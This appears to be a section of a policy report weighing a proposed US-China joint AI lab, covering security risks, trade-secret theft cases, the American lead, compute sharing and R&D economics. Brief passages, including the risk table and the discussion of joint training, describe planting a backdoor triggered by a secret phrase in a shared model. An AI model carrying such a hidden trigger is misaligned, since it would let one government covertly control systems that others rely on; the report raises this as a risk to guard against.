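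The OpenSeek plan would transfer know-how, weights and chips to China all at once. If China is six months behind, as Gan assumes, a copy of the best American model would save it about six months. Know-how could be worth more, because it would help with every later model. Dividing the two countries' compute equally would roughly quadruple China's compute, raising its share from about 12% to 50%. That may be the largest military transfer in the plan, but it is the easiest to reverse if the extra chips stay outside China and Chinese users reach them remotely. China might well refuse such terms, because the United States or the host country could then switch off most of its compute.

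### Four risks in three kinds of project

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together, and they distinguish four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, as training on human feedback did by making models more useful as well as safer. It might advance the rival's capabilities in particular. It might expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, two countries that study how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do have to describe the networks under attack. Joint work might also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw to exploit later, in shared software.

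The table applies these risks to three kinds of project. The first two columns follow Bucknall and colleagues' discussion, and the last extends it to joint training of a frontier model, which they don't assess.

| Risk | Research on verification tools | Shared test of dangerous capabilities | Joint training of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing capabilities everywhere | Low, since most tools confirm known facts | Mostly indirect, if developers train their models toward the test | High, since a more capable model is the aim |
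| Advancing the rival's in particular | Low if the partners limit what inspectors see | Serious if testers share ways to get the most out of a model | High for the partner that starts behind |
| Exposing other sensitive information | Some, about chips and data-centre security | High for tests of cyberattack or weapons skills | High if staff learn how the site and its suppliers protect themselves |
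| Openings for harm | Backdoors that let a country fake compliance | Low for a shared set of questions, higher with access to models | Theft of weights, misuse of chips, hidden behaviour in the model |

The objection is weaker for verification because most tools only confirm something the owner already knows, such as how much compute a training run used. The partners can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors might still learn about chips or security systems inside a data centre. Some proposed devices would reduce this risk by working separately from the AI chips, so nobody has to reveal how the chips are built. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public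 and paying people who find flaws.

They also consider shared protocols suitable for rivals. These are written procedures or standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a method for protecting model weights. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know, so they reveal little. Governments sometimes steer international standards to favour their own companies, but this is more a commercial problem than a military one.

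A shared test of dangerous capabilities is harder. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the methods they use can also improve the model. Asking a model to think step by step was once such a method, and developers now build the instruction into some models. A military programme could also use a reliable score for skill at breaking into networks to measure its own progress. Rivals could avoid most of these difficulties by testing for false or biased answers instead, or by using secure test environments that keep the questions private. But neither government would learn from tests for bias whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is the result they would most want to share.

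Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperating on verification and protocols is less challenging for rivals than cooperating on evaluations and shared infrastructure, though they don't advise against work on the latter two. They compare the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later research, so their ranking can't show where cooperation would do the most good.

Joint training of a frontier model does badly on every risk and exposes both partners to harm. Someone on the training team could teach the model to behave differently whenever it encounters a secret phrase. If the American and Chinese versions came from one base model, as Goldstein and Salib propose, that person's government might gain some control over the other country's systems. Even without sabotage, each government could practise attacks on its rival's model, or on something very close to it.

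Shared infrastructure does have one security advantage. Bucknall and colleagues think that partners with access to the same infrastructure would more easily notice one another's progress toward a decisive capability. But they would see only the work done on the shared machines, and a government with a secret national project would do its military work elsewhere.

### Thefts from American AI companies

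Ding's case is the best-known theft of American AI secrets for use in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During that time Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and began founding another. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

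In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out those counts because he found too little evidence of this (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

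In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so officials didn't need to show a link to the Chinese state, which prosecutors had failed to prove. Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

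The case is good evidence that one insider can take a great deal, but not that the Chinese military benefits. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors had connected Ding to Chinese technology companies. Those companies could have passed secrets to the Chinese government, but nobody has shown that they did.

Other insider cases do not involve Chinese startups. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving data to places including Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. That case concerns phone processors, not AI models. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of trying to record conversations with a hidden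 device, according to the department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A company can do this with ordinary user access, without an insider. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied in July that the United States was politicising technology and using groundless pretexts to sanction Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, the ministry threatens countermeasures but also asks for more dialogue on AI.

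Both supporters and opponents of pooling can cite theft and distillation. If rivals already obtain American methods without permission, pooling gives away less than it seems to. But Ding had no permission to share Google's designs, whereas a joint lab would give that kind of access to every foreign researcher who needed it for the job.

### Links between Chinese research and the military

The third step of the objection relies heavily on China's policy of military-civil fusion. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress describes the policy as a Communist Party strategy "aiming to mobilize non-military resources and expertise for military application". Under such a policy, a Chinese university or company could not easily promise that its work will never reach the armed forces.

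American institutions disagree about how widely to apply this suspicion. The 2020 proclamation on visas covers people with ties to bodies that support the strategy. In 2022, a strategy group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended that the university accept no visitors or postdoctoral researchers from seven Chinese universities with close military ties, nicknamed the "Seven Sons of National Defence" (Cook, 2026, *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*). The group also warned staff against Chinese recruitment programmes that aim to transfer technology. Both measures leave most Chinese universities open to collaboration.

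In July 2026 the US Department of Defense put some Chinese research institutions on a sanctions list. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised to protect the institutions' rights and normal scientific exchange, according to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026). The listing alone doesn't show that any particular joint project has helped the Chinese military, and the ministry's protest doesn't settle what the institutions do.

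Suspicion also falls on innocent people. Cook mentions two scientists, Gang Chen and Feng "Franklin" Tao, who spent years clearing their names after false accusations. Some American AI companies work for the US military, so China could raise the same objection to pooling with them.

Military-civil fusion matters more for a joint lab than for ordinary research. American universities can choose partners with no known military ties, as the MIT group recommended. In OpenSeek, the Chinese government itself would be a partner with its own version of the model, so the army could use the lab's work without anyone smuggling it out of a university.

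### Replies from supporters of pooling

Goldstein and Salib largely accept that pooling helps a rival. They argue that when researchers from rival countries share ideas in the same lab, "leaks are a feature", because every idea adds to the progress that both countries want. In their view, a stronger rival is not a threat as long as neither country gets ahead.

Giving both superpowers the same model is a serious answer to the fear that one will dominate the other, but a much weaker answer to concerns about other military and police uses of AI. Each government may hesitate to attack the other, but that doesn't protect dissidents under surveillance or a small country facing cyberattacks. Sharing a model might also upset the balance between the superpowers. If one has more drones and the other has better satellites, a model that is excellent at controlling drones would help the first more.

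The balance also depends on the partnership lasting. If it breaks up, both countries keep the know-how, but only one may have the chips and factories to make full use of it. That would probably be the United States at first, but in time it might be China, with American methods and a larger chip industry of its own.

A second reply is that open research contains few secrets. In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* (The National Interest), Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposes that the United States and China jointly fund an AI safety institute while continuing to compete on AI development. Most research on alignment, which aims to make AI do what people intend, appears in scientific journals, so a spy at the institute would have little to steal. De Luca-Baratta cites an East-West systems institute from the Cold War, where fears of espionage proved largely unfounded because the research wasn't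 secret.

The reply is convincing for that kind of institute, and it fits the finding by Bucknall and colleagues that rivals can most easily share what they already know. It becomes weaker as safety research gets closer to frontier models, because researchers may need access to unreleased models and some of their methods will make those models more capable. The reply fails for a lab that holds the best weights in the world, because the weights are the secret. Publishing them would remove the reason to steal them, but it would also let every other government and any terrorist group with enough chips use them.

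Supporters can also reply that a joint site is easier to guard than many separate companies, and several of the proposals depend on this. Measures such as MAGIC's isolated laboratory and compartmentalised teams, MacAskill's split key and Brundage's secure data centres could make theft by outsiders much harder than at today's companies.

They would protect less against insiders, who need access to do their jobs. Suppose a joint lab employs 500 researchers from a rival country, and five of them secretly work for that country's military. A screening process that catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of the others would catch four of the five and flag about 25 innocent researchers. The remaining agent would be enough to defeat the screening if he or she could copy the weights. Compartments and strict limits on copying would reduce the danger. But compartments also restrict the free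 exchange of ideas that Goldstein and Salib count among the main benefits of their lab, so OpenSeek can't make full use of both replies.

A simpler problem with OpenSeek is that the weights might have to leave the guarded site. If China ran its version of the model in its own data centres, the Chinese government would have the weights from the first day, and guards would protect them only from third parties. Keeping both versions at the site and allowing only remote access would prevent this. But a member could still use the model's answers to train its own model, and could ask it for military help unless the lab monitored its own member governments.

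Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for securing model weights while each keeps its own security measures confidential. But at a joint site, both governments would want to inspect the measures themselves before trusting them with the world's most valuable model, and each would learn where they were weakest.

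## The competition objections about national advantage and monopoly

Even with perfect security, a joint lab would end the United States' lead in AI and leave the world with fewer independent developers. Critics raise both as objections about competition, but for different reasons. The strategic objection is that the United States is ahead of China and should stay ahead. The economic and political objection is that several separate developers do better work than one big organisation and pose less of a threat to everyone else.

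Someone can hold either view without the other. The US commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 was willing to concentrate American effort in one programme to beat China. An economist who distrusts monopolies might dislike that programme and OpenSeek equally.

### The case for keeping an American lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect statements from people who want the United States to develop AGI first. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. The commission asked Congress to fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called it "imperative that the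 United States and its allies win this race".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind such statements: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let a country dominate the others, a country's security depends on who gets that control, and somebody else is racing or will be. A joint lab with China looks worst under the third assumption, because many people who would accept a world led by democracies would not accept one in which the Chinese Communist Party has an equal share of the most powerful technology. In his Forethought note proposing Intelsat for AGI, William MacAskill expects democratic governments to be more willing to reflect on moral questions and to compromise.

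The other argument for a lead is that it gives the developer time. Belfield thinks an allied project well ahead of its rivals could test its systems properly. MacAskill wants the developer to be able to stop for a few months at a time during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Such a period would also make a small lead more valuable. Suppose the follower is seven months behind when the leader's AI starts making research ten times as fast. By the time the follower reached the same point, it would be nearly six years behind, measured at the old speed of research, unless it had stolen or copied some of the leader's work.

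Companies also use the race as an argument against regulation. OpenAI has told the US government that restricting the use of copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China.

### How large the lead is

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. Private tests are probably a better guide because developers can train their models to do well on public ones, though CAISI is part of the government of one of the two competing countries.

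The Next Web (2026) reported a figure from Stanford's AI Index that sounds much smaller, a gap of 2.7% in March 2026. The percentage means very little, because it compares scores from Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and the zero point of those scores is arbitrary. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and ByteDance's had 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

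A single release can change estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica said that Chinese models might now be only two or three months behind, rather than the six to nine months people used to cite. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead at six to twelve months, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm expected the gap between the best open-weight and closed models to shrink from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By early December Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind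 again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably because newer American models had scored higher.

Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months. They cover only released models, and nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

The lead in chips is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses this kind of gap to argue for keeping the export controls. It calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more compute than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029.

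The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its models are only around half a year ahead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same commission that wanted a Manhattan Project, credits China's open-weight strategy with keeping its labs close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. Compute may matter more later, when companies run millions of AI systems at once.

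### Whether a lead would buy safety

A national lead gives a country time only if its developers pause to use it. The three leading American companies compete with one another, and any one that paused would lose its position to the other two long before China caught up. In 佘's account of the autumn of 2026, for example, OpenAI released two leading models in September, Anthropic released one the same month, and Google followed in October, while all three companies were calling for a slowdown in frontier AI.

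This is a serious problem for the argument that a lead makes AI development safer. In the Armstrong model, a large lead makes the leader more careful, but the leader is a single team. Several American companies share the lead over China, so the government would have to regulate them together or merge them for the lead to make them more careful. Regulation seems simpler and doesn't require a joint lab, but supporters of a lead often oppose it because rules might let China catch up.

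A more basic reply is that the United States can keep a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think most American politicians want only the general lead. They also point out that a country might gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from inventing it first. China may already be doing well at this. Luong reports that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family of variants on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

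Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race would probably undermine liberal democracy in the United States, which the race was meant to protect. An AI strong enough to overpower foreign armies would also give whoever controls it enormous power at home, and a government in a race would build it quickly and in secret, without public debate. Their argument doesn't make Chinese control any more attractive, but it weakens the third assumption behind racing, that a democracy would control the AI, because the country might no longer be a democracy by the end of the project.

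Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response to a short lead was to collaborate. DeepSeek's r1 had just matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning. With a short lead, the United States does give up less by sharing a model, since China would soon have something similar, but it gives up just as much by sharing chips.

### The price of equality

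OpenSeek would require the two countries to split inference compute about equally. The shares most often cited, from Abecassis and colleagues, are 75% of world compute for the United States and 15% for China. Together they have 90%, so each would get 45%. The United States would give up 30 of its 75 points, or two fifths of its compute, and China's would triple. A project that also gave equal shares to the EU, with 5%, and India, with about a third of one percent, would cost the United States much more:

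| Equal split among | Share for each | US compute given up | China's compute becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 45% | 40% | 3 times as large |
| US and China, on Epoch AI's newer shares (72% and 10%) | 41% | 43% | 4.1 times as large |
| US, China and EU | 32% | 58% | 2.1 times as large |
| US, China, EU and India | 24% | 68% | 1.6 times as large |

The India figure covers only its enlarged public pool, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* acknowledges that the dataset behind the older shares covers only 10–20% of world capacity. The United States would still lose a lot on any plausible figures.

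Transferring 30% of the world's compute to China would take the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, more than Google owns. This figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million, a quarter of the world total. At roughly $31,000 each, the 2025 price, the chips would cost nearly $190 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The transfer would also be twice the three million chips that the Council on Foreign Relations paper warns against.

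The transfer could be smaller. If half of each country's chips run finished models and the other half train new ones, splitting only the chips that run models would halve the transfer, though owners can switch many chips between the two uses. In Tan's model, the second country needed as little as 40% of the benefits to stop rushing. If China received 40% of the two countries' compute instead of 50%, the United States would give up 28% of its own.

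The countries could also leave existing chips where they are and give China all the new ones until it caught up. If their combined compute doubles every nine months, that would take about seven months. American compute would not grow during that time, which is bearable, but the United States would end up with no more than China, and supporters of a lead want the compute precisely in order to have more.

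### What might persuade the United States

Goldstein and Salib write that peace on AI requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Their claim leaves out the chips and assumes that American leaders see a lead only as a way to dominate, when many see it as protection.

MacAskill gives the most detailed account of why Washington might join an international project. Partners could share the costs, provide researchers and guarantee supplies of chips. They could also threaten to ban American AI products from their markets, build a rival project or, in the case of the Netherlands, withhold the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill admits that such threats are far from current politics, but thinks they need not be very credible because his plan asks little of the United States, which would keep 52% of the votes.

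OpenSeek would require much more of the United States and offer it less in return. China doesn't supply the machines or the leading chips that American companies need, so the best it can offer is its researchers and an end to the rivalry. These would matter most if American leaders thought racing was likely to end in war or loss of control. MacAskill similarly argues that American leaders might make large sacrifices to control an intelligence explosion if they believe one is coming, but that if they expect AI to be about as important as electricity, sharing costs becomes the main attraction. He thinks the second situation, or something close to it, is more likely. In that situation the United States has no obvious reason to give China two fifths of its compute.

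Timing is also an obstacle to a deal. The United States has little reason to share while it is far ahead. Once China has caught up, the United States gives up less by accepting equality, but China has less to gain from the lab. A deal seems most likely when neither side can tell who will be ahead in a year. The measured gap between their models changed often during 2026, which may be bringing the two countries closer to that point in models, but they are nowhere near it in compute.

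### What economics predicts about shared research

Economists have asked for decades whether rivals do more or less research when they cooperate on it. The standard model comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 paper, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, x, which lowers its cost per unit. A fraction β of that cost reduction spills over to the other firm for free. The firms then compete by choosing how much to produce.

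If firm 1 does research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost is A − x₁ − βx₂. The price is a − b times total output, and research costs each firm γx²/2, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. When both firms have chosen their best output, firm 1 produces:

q₁ = [a − A + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The result depends on the sign of 2β − 1, where β is the share of the benefit that spills over to the other firm. If β is below one half, the expression is negative, and research by firm 2 takes sales from firm 1. If β is above one half, firm 1 gains more from the shared knowledge than it loses to a stronger competitor. A firm that decides alone ignores this effect on its rival. Partners who decide together take it into account, so they do less research than competitors when β is below one half and more when it is above.

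Here is an example in which a − A is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2:

| Share of benefit that spills over | Research per firm, deciding separately | Research per firm, deciding together | Fall in unit cost, separately | Fall in unit cost, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | 16 | 32 | 19 |
| 50% | 22 | 22 | 33 | 33 |
| 80% | 18 | 31 | 32 | 56 |
| 100% | 14 | 40 | 29 | 80 |

In the last row, the firms share everything they learn. If they also decide together how much research to do, as the members of a joint lab would, they do more research than in any other case. If they still decide separately, they do the least, because each waits for the other to fund the research. An agreement to publish all AI research might therefore reduce the amount of research done, where a full joint lab would increase it.

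These firms cooperate on research but still compete for customers. When 80% of research spills over, a complete merger in this example raises research from 31 to 38 units per former firm but cuts total output from 104 to 84. Lower output is the usual complaint about monopolies, and it applies to AI if a merged lab would offer less access to its models or charge more for it.

The model is a poor fit for rival states. It assumes that each side wants profit and that a rival's success can hurt it only by reducing its sales. A government that fears conquest might prefer to gain nothing if its rival also gained nothing, and it would then refuse to cooperate however large the spillovers were. The model also leaves out disasters. Economists usually treat weaker research effort as a drawback, whereas people who fear a race want developers to move more slowly, so a prediction of weaker effort can be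 used to argue for or against pooling.

AI labs fit the model only slightly better. Research in the model brings steady and certain improvements, but AI labs also hope for rare, unpredictable breakthroughs. Spillovers in AI are unequal, since a follower usually has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from the follower. And the labs left out of a merger would benefit from anything the merged lab published.

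Even if the model fitted AI, nobody would know the value of β. China's short lag suggests that it gets a lot of American knowledge through published papers or distillation. But Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to its own new architecture, and 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. That suggests China depends less on American work than China's critics think, so β could be above or below one half.

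### Duplicated costs and independent attempts

Pooling has an economic advantage for AI because two labs that each train a similar model pay the training cost twice. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same whether one country uses it or twenty. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. At that price, two merged labs would save $6.6 billion per generation or could spend it on a run twice the size. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, doubling the compute is worth about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress.

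In return, the labs would give up independent attempts. Suppose two labs pursue different ideas for making AI safe, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 51%, so a merged lab that backed only one idea would need to raise that idea's chance from 30% to 51% to do as well. With five labs and a 20% chance each, the merged lab would need to raise its idea's chance from 20% to 67%.

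Having more labs raises the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe, just as it raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of five labs has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 23%, and merging them might bring it back toward 5%. Sastry and colleagues leave open which consideration matters more. They suggest that a single international project might be more efficient if every additional frontier developer brings large risks to safety and security, but they also note that parallel "bets" on safety may produce faster innovation, some of which other institutions could use.

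A possible compromise is to let only one group do the dangerous work of training the most powerful models, while many groups study how to make AI safe using models well below the frontier. This would keep much of the variety in safety research, but some safety problems may appear only in frontier models. A joint lab could also run several teams with different ideas, though they would share one management and one budget. A well-funded joint lab seems unlikely to put its best people on the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot developed because they were short of chips.

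In TechRadar's *AI belongs to humanity, not superpowers*, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who co-founded the AI company Sentient argues that no single nation should monopolise AI, because AI improves when people from many cultures find its faults and adapt it to their needs. This argument against American dominance applies equally to a lab run by two superpowers. The essay goes too far in predicting that open-source developers will always outpace closed systems. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

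Competition may not last even without a joint lab. Abecassis and colleagues think that very high training costs and low running costs push the industry toward a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If they are right, the alternative to a public monopoly is a private one. So far the market hasn't moved toward monopoly. Three American companies took turns in the lead in the autumn of 2026, and a Chinese startup was close behind.

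### Bureaucracy and concentrated power

MacAskill compares an international project, by which he mainly means a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, with three alternatives:

| Alternative | What the international project does better | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy, probably shares more benefits and may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors overtake it or lead to fatal mistakes; more people with access to secrets |
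| Private companies under regulation | Reduces racing if it gets a monopoly; governments may improve security | Concentrates power and may reduce innovation |
| A global project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up, concedes less to authoritarian governments and avoids deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China, so racing or war is more likely |

He tentatively prefers the international project. His main doubts are that nobody has tried such an arrangement, that it might make worse decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

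OpenSeek would do better than MacAskill's coalition at including China, but it would concede more to authoritarian governments. Its bureaucracy might well be worse too, because two equal partners have to agree on every question or leave it undecided, while the American majority in Intelsat for AGI can settle most questions.

Even joint projects between allies run into trouble. Belfield's preferred comparison for an allied project is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with partners that included Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and which became notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield also says that protection against foreign spies would mean windowless rooms, no personal devices, intrusive vetting and travel restrictions for staff. These conditions would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their work. Many government facilities also refuse people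 who have close relatives in a rival country. A US-Chinese lab could not apply that rule, because it would exclude half the staff.

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and the members would insist on checks. If each leader had a one-in-ten chance of wanting to be a dictator, independently of the others, the chance that at least five of nine did would be under one in a thousand. But this protection works only if the other members can stop an ambitious one. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States can pass ordinary decisions alone, so the coalition's safety would depend mostly on the United States.

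A joint lab would stop the United States and China from dominating each other, but together they could become very hard for anyone else to resist. India and the EU would face one supplier of the best AI, run by two governments that had agreed not to compete. They benefit from the present rivalry because a country that one power cuts off can turn to the other. Sastry and colleagues say an international AI project could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. In the worst case they consider, an oppressive government monopolises the technology.

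Belfield objects that private companies are not a safe alternative, because a few executives would make decisions that affect all of humanity while shareholders press them to release products quickly. But several regulated companies can at least check one another, and a government can check all of them, whereas a government that owns the only lab needs somebody else to check it.

### Labs, investors and competition law

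Merging a top American lab with a top Chinese one would involve the labs' owners, but Goldstein and Salib write as if governments could arrange it. Belfield estimates that buying the leading American AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that taking them without payment would bring lawsuits and fierce political opposition. He notes that AI executives hold much of their wealth in company shares, and that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American stock index. A government that stopped these companies from profiting from AI could damage the whole market.

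For this reason, Belfield and MacAskill both prefer to pay companies to take part. A project that promised big contracts and more compute than anyone else could raise might attract OpenAI's investors. OpenSeek could offer those too, but it would share its best model with a rival country and split the chips that run it, in order to prevent the kind of lasting advantage those investors paid for. Abecassis and colleagues interpret Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic and the planned $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, as bets that frontier AI will give its developers such an advantage.

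If a lab lost its independence, researchers who disliked the merger could leave for Google or Anthropic and take their know-how with them. The two governments could stop this only by bringing those companies into the project, which would make it the monopoly its critics fear.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and authorities in the EU, China and India review large mergers too. The US government can also block foreign investments on national-security grounds, and a Chinese share in OpenAI would surely raise security concerns. American law is more lenient towards joint research. Under a 1984 law, courts weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms, and partners who notify the government of their plans face lower damages if they lose a lawsuit. A limited safety programme could probably use that law, but a merger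 of two frontier labs goes well beyond what it covers.

An agreement to slow down raises a separate legal problem, because competing companies that jointly hold back their products look like a cartel, whatever their motives. However, companies can lawfully obey government limits, and Congress can exempt an industry from competition law, as it has done before. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted a joint lab, they could change the law more easily than compensate the shareholders.

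## How far AI research has split between the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than the researchers of any other two countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Britain and Australia were far behind as China's next most frequent partners. By this measure, American and Chinese researchers are already used to working together, which would make a joint lab easier to start. Yet most people who study these papers closely conclude that the two countries are moving apart. Both findings can be right because AI research as a whole has grown so fast that even a large number of joint papers can be a shrinking share of the total.

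### Why counts and shares disagree

For example, suppose American researchers publish 1,000 AI papers in one year and Chinese researchers publish 200, and 50 of these are joint papers. Some years later, each country publishes 1,500, of which 150 are joint.

To estimate how many joint papers to expect by chance, we also need to know how many papers each country writes with foreign partners. Suppose the American total rises from 400 to 800, the Chinese total from 100 to 800, and the sum of all countries' totals from 1,000 to 3,000. If countries chose partners at random, in proportion to these totals, the expected number of US-Chinese papers would be the American total times the Chinese total, divided by the sum for all countries. That gives 400 × 100 / 1,000 = 40 papers at first and 800 × 800 / 3,000 ≈ 213 later.

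| Measure | Earlier year | Later year | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 50 | 150 | Up |
| Joint papers as a share of the two countries' combined output | 4.3% | 5.3% | Up |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 5% | 10% | Up |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 25% | 10% | Down |
| Joint papers compared with chance | 25% above | 30% below | Down |

The same two years can look like a tripling of cooperation or a split, and the best measure depends on the question. The count is useful to a government staffing a joint lab, because it suggests how many researchers already have colleagues in the other country. The comparison with chance is better for finding out whether something, such as politics, language or distance, is keeping researchers apart.

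All these measures assign papers to countries by the authors' institutions, not by where the authors come from. The difference is large in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of top AI papers, which found that authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as authors from the United States did. A paper by two former classmates from China counts as joint if one works at a university in Beijing and the other at one in California. If the one in California moves back to China, their next paper together counts as purely Chinese.

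### What two million papers show

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compare actual collaboration between countries worldwide with the level expected by chance. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, a free database of scientific publications. For each year, they built a network linking countries whose researchers wrote papers together, with stronger links for more papers. They built a second network from citations to measure how much each country's research draws on the others'. The second network also includes 1.2 million papers from outside AI, published up to 2023, that cite the AI papers.

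Raw counts of joint papers can obscure how important a partnership is to each country. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for about 5% of Italy's 3,630 joint papers with all countries and about 15% of Tunisia's 352, so the tie with France is much more important to Tunisia than to Italy.

To apply this reasoning to every pair of countries at once, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random versions of each year's network. In these versions each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, but who works with whom is otherwise random. The average across the 500 versions is the expected number of papers for each pair. Each pair then gets a score:

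z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation of the random numbers

A score of 0 means that two countries work together as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means that they work together less. Under the formula behind the random networks, the standard deviation for two large countries is about as big as the expected number of joint papers, so the score is roughly the percentage difference between the real number and the expected one, written as a decimal. If 1,000 joint papers are expected and the countries write 600, they score about −0.4. If the expected number later rises to 3,000 and the real number to 1,200, the score falls to about −0.6, even though the countries have doubled their joint work.

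This also means that no large pair can score much below −1, so the test isn't very sensitive to shortfalls. Gallo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a correction for the extra variation, and the gap between the United States and China became clearer. Shuffling the networks in a different way also supported their main results.

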